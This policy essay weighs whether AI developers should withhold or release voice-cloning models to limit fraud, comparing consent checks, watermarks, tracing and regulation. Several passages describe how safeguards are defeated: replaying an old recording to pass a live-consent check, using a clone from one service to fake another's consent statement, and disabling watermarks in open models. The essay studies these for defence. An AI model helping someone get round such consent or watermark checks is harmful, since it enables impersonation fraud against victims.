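Suppose, purely for illustration, that voice cloning adds £50 million a year to fraud losses, and that all the criminals responsible would use one new model if they could. Its developer withholds it, and 90 per cent of them use another tool and do just as well. Withholding the model then prevents about £5 million of losses. More generally:

Losses prevented = losses added through the model × (1 − share of criminals who switch × relative takings with the other tool)

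Relative takings are the amount a criminal steals with the other tool divided by the amount they would have stolen with the withheld model. The result depends heavily on the assumptions, which are all invented here.

| Assumption | Losses prevented |
|---|---|
| 90% switch and do just as well | £5m |
| 90% switch but take a fifth less | £14m |
| Only a fifth of the losses would have come through this model, and 90% of its users switch and do just as well | £1m |
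| All developers withhold similar models, and only 40% of criminals find another tool | £30m |

The benefit of withholding a model nearly triples if the substitute available to criminals is slightly worse, so it matters how good the substitute is as well as whether one exists. The benefit is also much larger if developers withhold their models together, but each can reasonably say that withholding its model alone would achieve little.

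Nobody appears to have measured the share of criminals who switch. It is probably high for text, because OpenAI finds that the groups it bans often use several companies' models. It may be lower for beginners who clone voices. The magician who faked President Biden's voice used a cheap commercial service that required no technical skill.

Withholding a model also denies it to honest users. If withholding it prevents £5 million of fraud, but defenders would have used it to prevent £8 million, net losses are £3 million higher. Withholding voice models probably does more harm outside fraud. OpenAI, for example, says doctors used its model and the soundtrack of a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour.

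### What developers did with their voice models

Meta's *Introducing Voicebox* (2023) describes a model that could match the style of a two-second audio sample. Because of "the potential risks of misuse", Meta withheld the model and its code but published audio samples and a research paper, which explained how it had built software to recognise Voicebox's output. Meta does not appear to have released Voicebox since. It put a demonstration of the successor model, Audiobox, online in December 2023, but this had closed by February 2026, according to an update to its original announcement (Meta, 2023).

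In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI had planned to offer it to as many as 100 developers but cut the number to about ten after hearing from policymakers, educators and others, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Those developers had to obtain the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored how the developers used it.

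Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, later announced broader availability of a product called Custom Voices, though still only for eligible customers. OpenAI does not say whether this product is based on Voice Engine. Customers must upload a recording of the speaker reading a fixed consent sentence, and the voice in it must match the sample they want to copy.

Microsoft kept its VALL-E 2 voice model for research, and Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* names the risks of fooling voice-identification systems and impersonating a particular speaker. The company sells access to a newer model, MAI-Voice-2, to customers who apply. In the tests reported in Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026), listeners preferred the generated speech 45.5 per cent of the time and real recordings 44 per cent of the time. Microsoft had also claimed human-level quality for VALL-E 2, so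 it now sells, with conditions, roughly the same capability it once withheld.

The third model, VibeVoice, was open-weight. Microsoft released it on 25 August 2025 and removed the code 11 days later because people had used it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). In a copy of the documentation on GitCode, a code-sharing site, the notice "Disabled due to widespread misuse" replaces the installation instructions. Microsoft does not explain what the misuse was, so the episode is not evidence of fraud.

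ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning to the general public, says it vets customers when they sign up and blocks clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices. Its *What are No-Go Voices?* describes the block as covering prominent public figures, so it might have stopped a clone of Italy's defence minister, but not one of a pensioner's grandson or a banker's lawyer.

xAI's *Custom Voices* offers cloning with fewer visible conditions. A user can upload up to two minutes of audio, start using the voice immediately and create 30 voices for free. The instructions don't mention a consent recording, although the sign-up process may include one. The service is available throughout the United States except in Illinois, which has an unusually strict law on biometric data. xAI does not say whether that law is the reason.

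### What consent checks can stop

In early 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six commercial products. Its report, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps to prevent cloning without consent. According to NBC Miami, those four (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required users to tick a box. Resemble AI required a live recording, so the testers played an old one from a computer. Descript required the speaker to read out a consent statement.

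Reports differ on how well Descript's check worked. IT Brew (2025) writes that a user could easily bypass it, while NBC Miami calls it somewhat effective because the statement was hard to fake without a clone from another service. Both accounts can be true because four of the other companies would make such a clone for anyone who ticked a box.

The same trick might work on OpenAI or Microsoft. Microsoft requires speakers to state their name and the company that will use the voice, and a recording taken from social media is unlikely to contain that statement. But a criminal could have a clone made elsewhere read it, and Microsoft would then have to recognise the recording as synthetic. That criminal would already have a clone and would gain only a better one, so a strict check at one company has little effect on fraud while other companies have weak checks. Because this attack may be possible,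 Microsoft AI's claim that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible" with its product is hard to accept without an independent test.

Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated its test, so it is unclear which of the six companies have improved. Biometric Update reported that ElevenLabs responded to the findings by listing existing safeguards, including customer screening and its blocked voices. ElevenLabs says it also has a "voice CAPTCHA" meant to ensure that people who use its high-fidelity tool can clone only their own voice.

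| Model or service | Who can clone a voice with it | Consent check | Can the developer cut off access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicebox, VALL-E 2 | Apparently only the developer | Not applicable | Never released |
| OpenAI's Custom Voices | Eligible customers | Recorded statement that matches the sample | Yes |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Approved applicants | Recorded statement | Yes |
| ElevenLabs, basic tool | Customers | Tick-box when tested in 2025 | Yes |
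| ElevenLabs, professional tool | Customers | Voice verification | Yes |
| xAI's Custom Voices | Users in most of the United States | None mentioned | Yes |
| VibeVoice | Anyone with a copy | None | No |
| Qwen3-TTS, ZONOS3-Mini, X-Voice | Anyone | None that the developer can enforce | No |

Consent checks don't stop scammers from using invented voices. OpenAI lets all its API customers create a voice from a written description, and requires no consent recording because there is no speaker to ask. It forbids customers to imitate named people, but an invented voice is enough for a scammer posing as a bank employee the victim doesn't know.

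### Staged access, watermarks, tracing and early access

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users and looks for problems before giving it to more. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, by publishing four versions of increasing size between February and November. Kapoor and colleagues note that OpenAI found no evidence of misuse during that time, but this is weak reassurance because a developer can't see how people use a model they have downloaded. A leak can also end a staged release early. Meta offered its LLaMA language models only to approved researchers in March 2023, but someone soon leaked the weights.

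Watermarking hides a signal in the generated sound that software can look for later. ElevenLabs says it also attaches signed metadata, a record of where the audio came from, to its files. Metadata doesn't help someone who answers the phone, because the line carries only the sound, not the file. A watermark might survive the call, but the victim's phone or bank would have to check for it and for the different watermarks that many other developers use. OpenAI's announcement of Voice Engine gives no figure for how often software could detect Voice Engine's watermark.

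Watermarks are weaker still in open-weight models, because users can change the software. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that discusses how users disabled the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an open image model. Microsoft built an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark into VibeVoice, according to the model's description on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The company still withdrew the code within two weeks.

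Tracing links a suspicious recording to the account used to make it. ElevenLabs says it can do this for its own output, which should deter customers who signed up under their real names. Criminals can hide their identity by using stolen payment cards or another firm's access key. Tracing also requires a recording, and few people record their phone calls.

Early access gives defenders a new model, or samples of its output, before the public can use it. The experts interviewed by Kelley and colleagues expected attackers to gain first, and early access is meant to reverse that order. It could plausibly help against cloned voices, because detectors tend to do better on speech from generators whose output they were trained on. A developer could send detection companies thousands of sample clips without giving them the model.

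Nobody seems to have tested whether early access reduces fraud. A developer could start by sending clips to half of a group of willing detection companies a month before release, then comparing how many clones each half caught on the first day. The test would measure detection rather than fraud losses, but would cost very little.

### Hosted models and open weights

The developer of a hosted model can tighten its consent checks, close accounts or withdraw the model, but a developer that releases open weights loses control of them. In August 2026, almost a year after Microsoft removed the code for VibeVoice, the smaller version of the model, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, was still on Hugging Face under Microsoft's name. Another user had reposted someone else's copy of the larger version.

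An invented example shows what the option to withdraw could be worth. A developer believes there is a 10 per cent chance that its model would add £40 million a year to fraud losses, and a 90 per cent chance that it would add only £1 million. People would use the model for five years. If the developer releases the weights, the expected addition to losses is:

5 × (10% × £40m + 90% × £1m) = £24.5m

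If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one year in the bad case, the expected addition is:

10% × £40m + 5 × 90% × £1m = £8.5m

Being able to withdraw a model saves £16 million on average, but only if someone notices the extra fraud within a year and criminals don't then switch to another tool. If it takes three years to notice, the saving halves. A model's effect on fraud is so hard to isolate that a developer might never learn that it should withdraw the model, so better fraud data would make hosting more valuable.

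Open weights also have advantages for defenders. Kapoor and colleagues point out that organisations can run open-weight models on their own machines without sending sensitive data to the developer, which matters particularly in finance. A bank could analyse recordings of suspected scam calls this way. Researchers can also generate as many clones as they need to train a detector, and no company can withdraw the model halfway through the study.

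### Labelling and reimbursement law

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. People who use such a system to make a deepfake must generally disclose that it is one. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover these duties. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date, but the European Commission later proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add the marks.

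A scammer will not label a call that uses a cloned voice. The duty on developers is more promising because it doesn't depend on the criminal's cooperation. But like voluntary watermarks, it helps only if someone checks for the mark and the criminal has not removed it or used a model that never added one.

Consumer Reports argues that companies with minimal safeguards may already be breaking US consumer protection law. That would make commercial services responsible, but the law would be much harder to enforce against anonymous people who share copies of a model.

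Britain's reimbursement rules for authorised push payment fraud apply whether or not the criminal used AI. The paying and receiving banks split the cost of each refund equally, so both have a reason to stop fraudulent payments.

### Whether to withhold, release or act elsewhere

The main reason to withhold a model until defences exist is that a developer can release it later but cannot take it back once released. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all acted partly on this reasoning. Delay is most useful when a model is clearly better than anything criminals can get and defenders have a specific job to finish, such as ending voice authentication at banks. Without such a job, the delay has no clear end, because no detector will ever catch everything. Withholding a model no better than Qwen3-TTS, which anyone can download, would probably prevent very little fraud.

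Supporters of withholding generative models should care most about how many criminals switch to other tools when one is restricted. When a large commercial voice-cloning service tightens its consent checks, researchers could use decoy phone lines and audited fraud cases to see whether calls with cloned voices become rarer or just come from other tools. If the number of these calls and the losses from them stayed the same, the case for withholding a similar model would be very weak.

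Supporters of release argue that the marginal risk is small and that defenders need the tools too. The risk is plausibly small for another voice model of ordinary quality, but the gaps that Kapoor and colleagues found in earlier research do not show this, because they leave the size of the risk unknown. The argument about defenders is stronger for language models, which can help customers and investigators recognise a scam, than for voice cloning, which helps defenders mainly by supplying training data for detectors.

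Comparing languages could test the first claim. Suppose a new model produced the first convincing voice clones in a particular language. If cloned calls and losses then rose much faster among speakers of that language than among other people, that would be good evidence that the release had added substantial harm.

A third group would put duties on the companies that scams pass through and leave release decisions alone. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose stronger fraud-prevention duties on high-risk platforms. It also wants online marketplaces to verify sellers and keep payments on their own sites, and technology and telecoms firms to share intelligence about fraud. These measures would work against human scammers as well as generated voices, and criminals could not avoid them by downloading a different model.

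Telecoms firms matter more for voice cloning than their share of cases suggests. Only 17 per cent of British APP cases in 2025 began with a call or text, but those cases accounted for 28 per cent of losses. Their average loss was about £3,800, compared with £1,100 for cases that began online.

Duties on these companies take time to introduce and can't cover every payment, so developers still need to take care when releasing an unusually capable model. A regulator could test the duties by phasing them in, starting with some telecoms firms or platforms. If losses after a major model release rose just as quickly among those firms' customers as among other firms' customers, it would be much harder to argue that developers can leave fraud prevention to others.
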